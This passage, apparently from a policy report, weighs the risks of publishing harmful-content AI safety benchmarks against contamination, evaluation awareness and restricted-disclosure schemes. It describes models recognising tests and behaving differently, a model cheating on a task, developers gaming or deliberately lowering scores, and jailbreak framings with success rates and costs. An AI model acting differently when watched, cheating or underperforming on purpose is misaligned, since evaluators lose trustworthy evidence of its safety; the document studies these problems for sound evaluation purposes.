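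The trial suggests that novices need more than written information. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory work is easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But the models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current or future models could do.

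AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

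A published answer key adds little if someone who wants to cause harm can easily get correct answers from a model. It adds more if the best models refuse and the models that comply give poor answers. Better safeguards on AI models therefore make it more important to protect answer keys.

People searching for help with a problem sometimes find the benchmark it came from, even when they aren't looking for it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found questions from two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the first early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the second.

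### The record of misuse

No public report appears to trace an attack or other crime to a released harmful-content benchmark. The closest evidence concerns similar material.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 real software vulnerabilities, which a Chinese bug-reporting site gathered between 2010 and 2016. Someone had packaged the collection as an add-on for an AI coding assistant so that the assistant could learn from past cases. A cyber benchmark with worked answers could serve the same purpose, although this collection is not a benchmark. The report doesn't link the collection to a particular attack.

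Published jailbreaks have a weaker record of helping attackers. Computer Weekly, covering an earlier report by the same Google group, wrote that a "handful" of attackers had made low-effort attempts to use publicly known jailbreaks on Google's Gemini model. One group got a short program for converting data from one format to another, but Gemini refused a follow-up request. These attempts targeted a single company's model, and Google could count only the ones it noticed.

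The use of test material as training data is the hardest route to trace. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had intentionally removed, and 178 malicious datasets. An AI model sorted the entries, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The report doesn't trace the datasets to safety benchmarks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, sorts datasets by whether they contain toxic text or have had refusals removed. These categories don't show where the data came from, so it could include benchmark items.

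The number of uncensored models also affects Δp. Removing a model's safeguards once took some technical knowledge, but a tool released in late 2025 reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, the number of new uncensored models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Someone who wants a compliant model can therefore download one instead of training one on benchmark answers. This weakens the case against publishing ordinary harmful question-and-answer pairs. It does less to weaken the case against publishing expert weapons answers, because many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop and may lack expert knowledge.

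The lack of documented cases suggests that benchmark items are not a great help to ordinary scammers and hackers, since companies that monitor their users would probably have reported it by now. Less visible misuse could still go undocumented, because someone who downloads a file has no reason to mention it after a crime, and investigators may never ask where a prompt or training example came from.

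The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Suppose 100 weapons benchmarks had each been public for a year, and investigators would have recognised any attack that used them. If there were no attacks, the chance of one could still be as high as about 3% per benchmark per year, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing none. With H in the billions of dollars, a risk far below 3% would matter.

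### Annotators and people in the data

A benchmark can harm annotators even if no one misuses it, because they have to read the requests and answers to label them. BeaverTails has more than 300,000 human-labeled question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories, including child abuse and animal abuse. Each expert in the B3 pilot received roughly 200 to 400 answers about biological attacks. These numbers show how much disturbing material people may have to read, but not how it affects them.

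Annotators are exposed to harmful content before a benchmark is released, so withholding the benchmark doesn't undo their exposure. Sharing the labels could spare other people the same work. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* grades answers with a classifier from the BeaverTails project, which it says agrees strongly with human judgements. People still have to check such graders, and every public copy of a benchmark can expose new readers. *PatchBench* asks users to take precautions when displaying or sharing examples.

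Publishing a test item can itself harm a real person if the item contains their address, a threat against them copied from a forum or an image of their abuse. This harm doesn't depend on whether a reader learns to do anything, so Δp is the wrong measure of it. Each further viewer may add to the injury. Some of this material is illegal to share, whatever the researcher's purpose.

Benchmark makers can avoid much of this harm by inventing the people in their items. *PatchBench* contains prompts and synthetic variants and, according to its ethics statement, no personal records. If a real person's details get into a public release, deleting the original dataset may not be enough, because copies could remain elsewhere. 10a Labs describes a similar case in which an account with 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the models remained available elsewhere.

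## How publishing a test makes its scores less trustworthy

Once a benchmark's requests are online, a model may be trained on them, and its score is then weaker evidence of how it would treat requests it hasn't seen. This applies even to a list of rude requests without answers, which is almost no help to someone who wants to be rude. A benchmark's maker can therefore have a good reason to keep even harmless items private.

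### How a model comes to know the test

Accidental contamination can come from benchmark files on the web, papers that quote the items or forum threads that discuss them. A developer who deliberately trains on the items can pair them with the answers that score best. Training on near copies of the items also raises scores. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that training on a benchmark's format, and not only its contents, can raise a model's score above what it would get on unseen data.

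Refusal tests are especially easy to game in this way because the right answer to every harmful item is to decline. The model only has to learn what the test's requests look like, whereas on a quiz it has to learn a different answer to each question. In the cinema benchmark, one template produces "I am going to sneak into a cinema. What do you think?" A developer could train its model to decline anything that starts with "I am going to" and ends with "What do you think?" The model would pass every item made from that template and still help a user who asked which exit the staff don't watch.

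Harmless items with the same wording would reveal this trick, because the model would also refuse "I am going to bake a cake. What do you think?" But if the harmless items are also public, the developer can train the model on both kinds.

Jailbreak tests have the same weakness. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a system to recognise the features of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the request inside it is benign, so they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. They keep their attack prompts secret because of the risks of misuse and overfitting, which means tuning a model to one particular test.

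Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge can make its scores too high or too low. Accidental contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may have memorized the answers. A developer that wanted a low score on WMDP could train its model to get those particular questions wrong without changing the rest of its biology knowledge, so a low score is reassuring only if nobody has done this.

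A developer can even inflate a score without training on any of the items. For example, a developer might run 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 items and release the one with the best score. If each version would respond safely to 90% of all requests of the kind tested, and the versions' mistakes are unrelated, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. The released version will then score about 91.8% on average, even though it is no safer than the other 19.

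### Reading a gap between public and private scores

One way to look for these problems is to test the model on items it can't have seen. Suppose it gives safe answers on 95% of 1,000 public items and 85% of 1,000 comparable private ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance with a fresh draw of items, is

SE = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

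or about 1.3 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is more than seven times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 points. Luck is a very unlikely explanation. The model gave 50 unsafe answers on the public items and 150 on the private ones, so anyone who relied on the public score would expect a third of the failures that the private items produced.

This calculation treats the items as independent, but items made from templates aren't. If each set consisted of 100 fragments in ten templates, and the model always treated the ten versions of a fragment alike, each set would contain only 100 independent observations. The standard error would be about 4.2 points. A gap of 10 points would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but much less unlikely than if the items were independent.

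A better score on the public items than on the private ones suggests that the model was fitted to the public items, or that the developer picked the version that did best on them. The gap could also have more innocent explanations. The private items might be harder, perhaps because someone wrote them later or picked ones that earlier models had failed. The testers might have used a stricter grader or different settings for the private run. The developer might also have studied the public items to learn what the benchmark counts as unsafe, then trained the model on its own examples of those hazards. That would make the model safer, though most of all on the kinds of request the public items cover.

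Testing an older model on both sets helps separate these explanations, provided its training ended before the public items came out. Say the older model scores 80% on the public items and 79% on the private ones. The private items are then only about one point harder, which leaves nine points of the newer model's gap to explain, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if all four scores are independent. If the older model also scored 10 points lower on the private set, the newer model's gap is probably due to harder private items. A tester can also reword the public items. A model that has memorised their wording should do worse on the new versions, while one that has learned to avoid the hazard should do about as well as before.

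A small gap between the scores on the two sets is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If the owner made both sets from the same templates, a model that has learned to refuse prompts written from those templates will do well on both.

### Canary strings

The easiest defence is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's maker puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can also use it to test a model, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it.

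This works only with developers who choose to filter, and who filter well. It also fails when people copy the items without the string, which is likely when they quote ten requests in a blog post, translate them or paste them into a spreadsheet. Participants in the biology study described in the last section came across questions from two benchmarks posted in full online. A model's failure to complete the string doesn't prove much either, since the model may have trained on an unmarked copy, or have seen the marked file without memorising it. And a developer who wants to train on the test can delete the string first.

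### Held-out sets and what they protect

A held-out set doesn't depend on developers' cooperation in the same way. MLCommons's AILuminate has public practice prompts, which developers can use to see what kind of request to expect and to find weaknesses, and private prompts for the official test.

The grader needs protecting too. AILuminate uses AI models to judge answers, and a developer with access to those judges could run them on each answer before the user saw it and block whatever they marked unsafe. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, note that the developer could get a perfect safety score immediately. Because the score would be perfect even where the judges were wrong, it would hide their mistakes. AILuminate therefore keeps its judges private.

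McGregor and colleagues studied how well the makers of 26 benchmarks had guarded against problems like these. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions. The risk from each problem is its severity times its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, BenchRisk gives a severity of 0.8 to the problem that developers can run a test as often as they like. AILuminate restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 70% under BenchRisk's scoring. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points for this problem.

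The "longevity" score adds up these points across the problems that make a benchmark less reliable over time. It runs from 0, if the makers have addressed none of the known risks, to 100, if they have addressed them all.

| Benchmark | Longevity score |
|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 |
| MLCommons v0.5 | 21 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 |
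| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 |

Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the other benchmarks' low scores more to their makers' goals than to carelessness, because academic researchers are under pressure to publish data so that others can repeat their work. They don't want every benchmark to become private, and they acknowledge that a benchmark that researchers can download may advance the field faster.

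These scores are based on a benchmark's precautions, not on how many years it lasted. Experts estimated how much each precaution helps, and many of the precautions are forms of secrecy, so private tests were bound to do well. At least one of the BenchRisk researchers also worked on AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues also examined how quickly models improved on seven of the benchmarks. Scores on the private ARC-AGI rose little between 2019 and mid-2024 compared with scores on the others, but they call the sample far too small for conclusions. The private puzzles may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and models have since overcome the original ARC challenge too. Secrecy can slow contamination, but a private test can still become too easy as models become more capable.

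A held-out set can also leak through ordinary use. When a tester sends private items to a model on a company's servers, the company receives them and could keep them unless a contract or a technical barrier prevents it. Each reported score also reveals a little about the items. A developer who can submit 20 versions and pick the highest-scoring one can overfit to a private test without seeing any of its items, so limits on repeated runs matter.

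### Refreshed items

If items leak, their owner can replace them. New items help against memorisation if they are released after a model's training has finished. They also let the owner add new hazards and new ways of asking.

Someone has to write and check new test items, which for weapons questions means paying scarce experts repeatedly. The bigger difficulty is comparing scores over time. If a model scores 95% on this year's items and its successor scores 90% on next year's, the successor may be less safe or the new items may be harder. The owner could keep some old items in the new edition for comparison, but developers have had the longest to learn those. If the old model is still available, running it on the new items is better. A program can cheaply produce thousands of new requests overnight by putting new fragments into old templates, but a model that has learned to refuse the templates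 will refuse those requests too.

### Blind testing by a third party

In blind testing, an independent body holds the test questions and runs the models, so the developer learns its score without seeing the questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a program of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to its road map (NIST, 2026), volunteer data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and volunteer model providers submit models for testing. NIST then publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

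NIST's stated purposes include preventing contamination and allowing the use of data "where public distribution is undesired", both of which fit harmful-content benchmarks well. It eventually hopes to run hundreds of tests and to have enough security to handle controlled government information.

The program started small, with three tests and results from one model, and NIST will accept only a very limited number of additions in the first phase. NIST's announcement says the first tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, which gave August 2026 as the start of the first evaluations, described the program as focused on safety analysis, but the road map presents it as a way to measure performance. These details don't show how well the program would handle a refusal test, where someone has to judge thousands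 of open-ended answers.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can decline to take part. Blind testing also works best if the model runs on the tester's own machines. Many companies won't hand over their most valuable models, and sending the questions to the company instead leaks them, as described above.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test items. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) addresses it, along with fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, adversarial audits, and whether test results carry over to real use. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), newer models can often tell when they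 are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the person making the request already seemed to know what a good response would look like. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families did best in its family.

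These numbers measure what models can do when someone asks, which is probably more than they do unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, assuming the models answer honestly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. One of its questions is whether models are truly aware of a test or merely react to its format.

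A model that recognizes a test but mistakes its purpose can look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For instance, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real work. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a false purpose lowered their scores.

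One small experiment seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the main comparison uses a single task. The line also hints at what the test measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears to.

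That finding suggests how publication could make scores less trustworthy. A published benchmark usually comes with a paper explaining its purpose and scoring rules. A model that has read the paper and recognises an item could work out which answer the graders want, even if it has never trained on the right answer. No study here isolates this effect. The public benchmarks in EvalDetectBench were easy to recognise, but they might have been just as easy to recognise unpublished, because test questions often look artificial.

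There is good evidence that things other than publication also make models more aware of tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the speaker reports that some alignment training, meant to make a model behave better, at least doubled test awareness in OpenAI's o3. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Unrealistic details, such as a simulated tool that returns inconsistent data, can also give a test away.

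A benchmark's owner could measure the effect of publication by releasing a random half of the items with an explanation of the test and keeping the rest private. Models trained after the release would then be asked to distinguish items in both halves from real conversations. If they recognised the public half more easily and older models didn't, publication would be the likely cause. Without such a result, withholding items is a sensible defence against memorisation but a doubtful one against evaluation awareness. Models will still recognise private items that look like test questions, so testers also need realistic ones.

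### What secret tests can hide

A private test can contain errors for years without outsiders noticing. Suppose a test scores models by the share of its 1,000 "harmful" requests they refuse, but 50 of those requests are harmless. Model A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and helps with all 50 harmless ones. Model B refuses only 92% of the harmful requests, but also refuses all the harmless ones. Model A scores 90.3% and model B scores 92.4%, so model B ranks higher even though it is less safe and less useful. If the requests were public, a user of model A could find the mistake in an afternoon.

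The International Network's guide says that keeping questions or answers private can reduce contamination, but it also tells evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. Evaluators can't inspect items they don't have access to. Expert review before release helps, but the OpenEval paper found that some MMLU-Pro questions still separated strong models from weak ones poorly after such a review.

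Keeping a test secret can also favour companies whose staff work on it. AI companies employ many of the people who know how to write and check the private items and run the test. Maple and colleagues, for example, include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which build models. This isn't evidence that anyone has passed on private prompts. But a small developer with nobody on the project has to trust that its larger rivals haven't gained even a modest advantage, such as knowing how the graders treat a partial refusal.

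Outsiders often also have to trust that the test items have been kept secret. BenchRisk plans to accept benchmark makers' statements about their precautions without asking for evidence, so a maker who had secretly shared the items with a paying partner could keep a high longevity score by not disclosing it.

The imbalance is greater when the developer owns the test. OpenAI argues that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness than ordinary tests, but acknowledges that companies usually can't share users' conversations with outside researchers for privacy reasons. So the tests a model is least likely to recognize as tests may be ones that only its developer can run.

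Splitting the items into public and private halves, as AILuminate does, answers part of this objection. If the owner splits them at random, the two halves should be similar in quality. If outsiders find that 5% of the public items are faulty, about 5% of the private ones probably are too, and the owner knows to look for them. But this similarity also makes the public half ideal training material for a developer who wants to score well on the private half. Making the private items very different reduces that risk, but outsiders then learn much less about them from the public ones.

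## Ways to release part of a benchmark and guard the rest

The owner of a benchmark can release part of it by splitting it into public and private halves, publishing items with the dangerous words removed, giving the file to people who accept conditions, or letting outsiders run a test without seeing the questions. These controls differ mainly in whether anyone else gets a copy of the file. The owner can change the terms at any time until others have copies, and after that can only ask for them back.

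### Controls that hand over a copy

The most open control is redaction, where the owner replaces an item's sensitive words with placeholders before publishing it. Zhu and colleagues did this with the prompt templates of BioDisclose, their biomedical benchmark. In the cinema benchmark, "For a dissertation on cinema security, describe how people get in through the side doors" might become "For a [scholarly document] on [setting], describe [restricted objective]". Nobody vets the readers, who have to trust that the missing words were dangerous. Redaction takes expert time because someone has to decide what to remove from each item. The owner can't take back the published part, but the missing words stay private.

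A redacted template still reveals the framing, which is itself a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues also published how well each framing worked. Across five models, academic framing drew out usable details in 43.2% of attempts on average, and role-playing did so in 25.8%. A reader can pick the most effective template and put their own request in the brackets. This probably adds little risk because academic and role-playing framings are already so familiar. With a newly discovered jailbreak, the benchmark's owner would have to remove the framing but could often leave the request in.

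Benchmark owners can also require people to accept a use agreement before they get the data. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes about 9,200 unsafe requests for testing refusals, which people can use once they click to accept a licence. They may not pass the data on. If the owners ask, they must delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing, and the owners can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason. But the owners can't check that every copy has been deleted, because they can't inspect the computers of the people who downloaded the file. Hugging Face counted 1,129 downloads in a single month. An agreement is easy to set up, but one person who breaks it can be enough to leak the data.

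Older versions also stay in circulation. The March 2025 edition of *SORRY-Bench* has 440 basic requests because Xie and colleagues dropped "Impersonation", a category they considered ambiguous. Stanford AIMS Lab's page for the benchmark still lists 450, which matches the total before the change. That does no harm here, but if Xie and colleagues had dropped the ten requests because they were dangerous, the old copies would still contain them.

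The licence also does little to prevent contamination. It prohibits training models on the data "for any harmful purpose", but a developer that trained its model to refuse all 440 requests could argue that its purpose was harmless.

A gated download records who has agreed to the terms. On Hugging Face, an owner can require people to log in and share their contact details before they open the files. The owner then knows whom to ask to delete them, provided the details are real. A login page also stops simple web scrapers, which makes accidental contamination less likely. A gate that approves requests automatically takes little more work than a licence, but it doesn't stop someone with a throwaway email address.

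With a vetted network, the owner reads each request and decides who gets a copy. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI on how easily people can jailbreak leading models, leaves out some details of the successful attacks. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version, but must give their name, organisation and intended use. Reviewing requests takes staff time for as long as people keep asking.

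Vetting reduces the number of people who could leak a file, but the risk still grows with each copy. Suppose each person with a copy has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, through carelessness or theft, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n people, or about 10% for 10 people and 63% for 100. For 10 people, it rises to 26% over three years. The 1% is invented, but at any constant rate the risk grows with more people and more time, which is a reason to send each person only the items they need.

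### Controls that keep the file with its owner

An owner can instead run the test and release only the results, as NIST does in its blind-testing program. The developer has to trust the owner's score, and the owner has to pay for computers and staff. But the owner can close the service at any time, and outsiders will have only the scores.

If the model runs on its developer's servers, however, the owner has to trust the developer not to keep the items. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluators use settings under which the company retains no data. An evaluator can't easily verify either promise. The evaluators also gave Anthropic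 summaries of their early findings so that it could reproduce them, which may require telling the company something about the prompts that worked.

Another option is to let researchers read the items under supervision. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) discuss outside evaluators' access to companies' models and internal information, but the safeguards they list would also suit a weapons benchmark. These safeguards include non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, logs of which files someone opened, and reading rooms where staff escort visitors. A visitor could check an answer key without taking a copy home, but could still remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one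 to another.

These arrangements are expensive. Charnock and colleagues worry that even large AI companies may lack staff with the time and experience to run them. A university group with one benchmark would probably find it even harder. A shared reading room run by a government institute could spread the cost over many benchmarks.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program without letting even the machine's operator read the data inside. A benchmark's owner could put in the items and a developer the model, and only the score would come out. Both would inspect the program beforehand and then rely on the hardware. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools of this kind must handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. Refusal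 tests are harder to run this way because they need a grader, which would also have to run inside the enclave. Nobody could read the answers that were hard to grade unless the program released them. The developer never receives the items, so the owner can withdraw them after the test.

The most restrictive control is to show the items to nobody outside the organisation. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, keeps its benchmark items private "so they stay out of training data", according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Outsiders then can't check the items for mistakes, and employees can still leak them.

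A benchmark owner who is unsure about an item has a reason to withhold it at first, because the owner can still release it later but can't undo a release. That reason holds only if someone revisits the decision, and a researcher who has moved on to another project may never do so.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Several groups have tried to work out in advance which parts should go to whom. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop frontier AI, sorts the information in a biological safety evaluation into three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*. The March proposal covers benchmarks, red-teaming and trials with human participants. An asterisk means the tier may change depending on the result of the evaluation.

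| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level evaluation methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; models tested\*; task examples\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth evaluation methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
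| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the model's developer or a government agency | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

As a general rule, the Forum advises evaluators to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard. It says a public report on any benchmark should still include one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. It places private test items in tier 3 but adds that evaluators may sometimes want to share them through a trusted network.

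"Model enhancements" are techniques that improve a model's performance, such as fine-tuning or giving it extra tools. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted these to be public, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing which were used, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in tier 1. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent on enhancement without describing the techniques.

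The Forum gives conflicting advice on naming a vulnerable model. In the entry on models tested, it recommends naming a model that is already public because outside security experts could then help fix the problem. Later, it recommends against publishing that a particular model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a vulnerability in a public model could cite the Forum for either naming the model or withholding its name.

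Researchers can share information about a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The time limit suits models that run on a company's servers better than downloadable ones. The company can fix or switch off a model on its own servers, but copies downloaded before a fix will be just as vulnerable a year later.

### When the alarming results are the ones withheld

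Eight of the 18 entries in the Forum's table, including the headline findings, have an asterisk. If evaluators publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, people who read everything that is published will think the models are safer than they are.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If p is the share of evaluations with alarming results, a is the chance that evaluators publish an alarming result, and r is the chance that they publish a reassuring one, then

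alarming share of the public record = pa / (pa + (1 − p)r)

Suppose 20 of 100 evaluations are alarming, and evaluators publish every reassuring result but only half of the alarming ones. The public sees 10 alarming results out of 90, or 11% instead of 20%. If evaluators publish only a quarter of the alarming ones, the share falls to 6%.

The Forum's advice need not lead to this. The Forum suggests that when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers could keep most of the potentially harmful information private but still publish high-level information such as the overall risk level. If every evaluator did that, the public would know how many results were alarming and would lack only the evidence behind them.

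The Forum also reports that some experts think a company should be more open than usual when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Such an evaluation reveals less sensitive information, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. This rule is sensible because a false reassurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

But the Forum's proposal doesn't require evaluators to announce that a withheld result exists. The Forum advises teams to consider the outcome and the severity of the risk when they decide what to disclose. A customer might then be unable to tell an untested model from one that did so badly that the evaluator withheld the result. This has partly happened already. The published results for the B3 biothreat benchmark include a model that refused very few prompts, but omit its name. The Forum's member companies also have a conflict of interest, because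 they can cite safety as a reason to withhold results that would embarrass them.

An evaluator can publish an alarming result and name the model, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI reported that it cost $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked on most harmful requests in at least one area, and less than $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Timm and colleagues gave frontier companies the unredacted report before the public release so that the companies could correct errors and improve their defences.

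The ranking helps an attacker choose a model. But FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others anyway, and that the building blocks of some of the jailbreaks were on public forums and in code repositories. The ranking is probably more useful to customers and governments, who are less likely to run hundreds of thousands of attack prompts themselves.

If evaluators publicly registered each test before running it, readers could see when a result was missing and treat that as a warning. A smaller problem is that if evaluators published reassuring results immediately, readers would correctly take a delay as bad news about the model. Publishing all results after the same delay, say three months, would hide which ones were alarming while developers worked on fixes, but users would wait longer for reassuring results.

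### BioDisclose's plan to sort answers by severity

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues set out a plan to release only part of BioDisclose publicly. The public gets the list of risk areas, redacted descriptions of the 24 scenarios, redacted prompt templates, the rubric, the grading and statistics code, and overall results. Unredacted high-risk prompts, operational details and the most serious answers are available only through controlled access, if at all.

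The plan for releasing the models' answers depends on how much each one gives away. Answers at levels 0 and 1, which are refusals and general concepts, can usually be released after routine screening. Level 2 answers may need redaction first, and complete level 3 answers stay out of the public release. Based on the rates Zhu and colleagues report, about 1,530 of the 2,400 answers are at level 0 or 1, about 810 are at level 2 and 57 are at level 3. The plan therefore withholds only about 2% of the answers completely, but someone may have to edit about a third of them.

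This depends on sorting the answers correctly. Zhu and colleagues used a program to assign the levels and checked it against human judgements of 250 answers. The program missed about 9% of the answers that people placed at level 2 or above. If the team sorts by the program's labels alone, some answers with usable details will get only routine screening.

The plan also allows the team to publish scores and human labels without the text of the prompts. Each item has a code for its risk area, scenario, framing and wording, and releasing these codes with the scores would let outsiders check the averages without reading a dangerous prompt.

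To get the restricted material, researchers have to state their research purpose, intended use, data-handling plan and any relevant institutional affiliation. Approved users should agree not to redistribute the material, quote sensitive parts in public or use it to make a model more capable. They may receive only the part they need. The access plan doesn't specify who will judge requests or how quickly. It also includes no appeal for rejected requests and no date for reconsidering the restrictions.

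### Navaie's disclosure ladder and review committee

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of research norms under which researchers should make their evidence public unless they document a reason to withhold it. The code includes a four-step disclosure ladder for deciding what to release.

| Step | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation pipeline, overall results and a summary of the uncertainties |
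| Public with redactions | Public material without sensitive prompts, model weights or attack details, plus a logged reason |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who want to repeat the work or attack the system |
| Delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk falls or protections exist |

The ladder has no step for permanent secrecy. Navaie compares the ladder to how drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be to publish the rubric, test conditions and results while restricting the dangerous items.

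Under Navaie's code, a committee must approve each restriction. It includes at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge involved is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert. But the company still needs a named external reviewer if the research claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, or if someone will use the claim to justify a deployment or governance decision. If a claim will support such a decision, the committee must be a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people.

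The committee fills in and signs a five-part form. For the heist-film jailbreak from the cinema benchmark, it might read as follows:

1. **Threat model:** Anyone with a chatbot account could put a more harmful request into the heist-film wrapper.
2. **Plausibility and expected harm:** Reuse is likely, and the harm depends on the worst request that the wrapper gets past a model's safeguards.
3. **Possible mitigations:** The authors could describe the wrapper in general terms and give the text only to vetted testers.
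4. **Disclosure level:** Controlled access.
5. **Re-evaluation:** In 12 months, or when the affected developers have fixed their models.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to reject the restriction. A public log records the disclosure level, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the members who signed. Navaie expects named members to be more careful, because their reputations are at stake.

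Anyone can challenge a restriction as too broad or unsupported by the threat model. They can also object that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the restriction is past its re-evaluation date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. But the public log contains only a brief rationale, so challengers may have to dispute a threat model they haven't seen.

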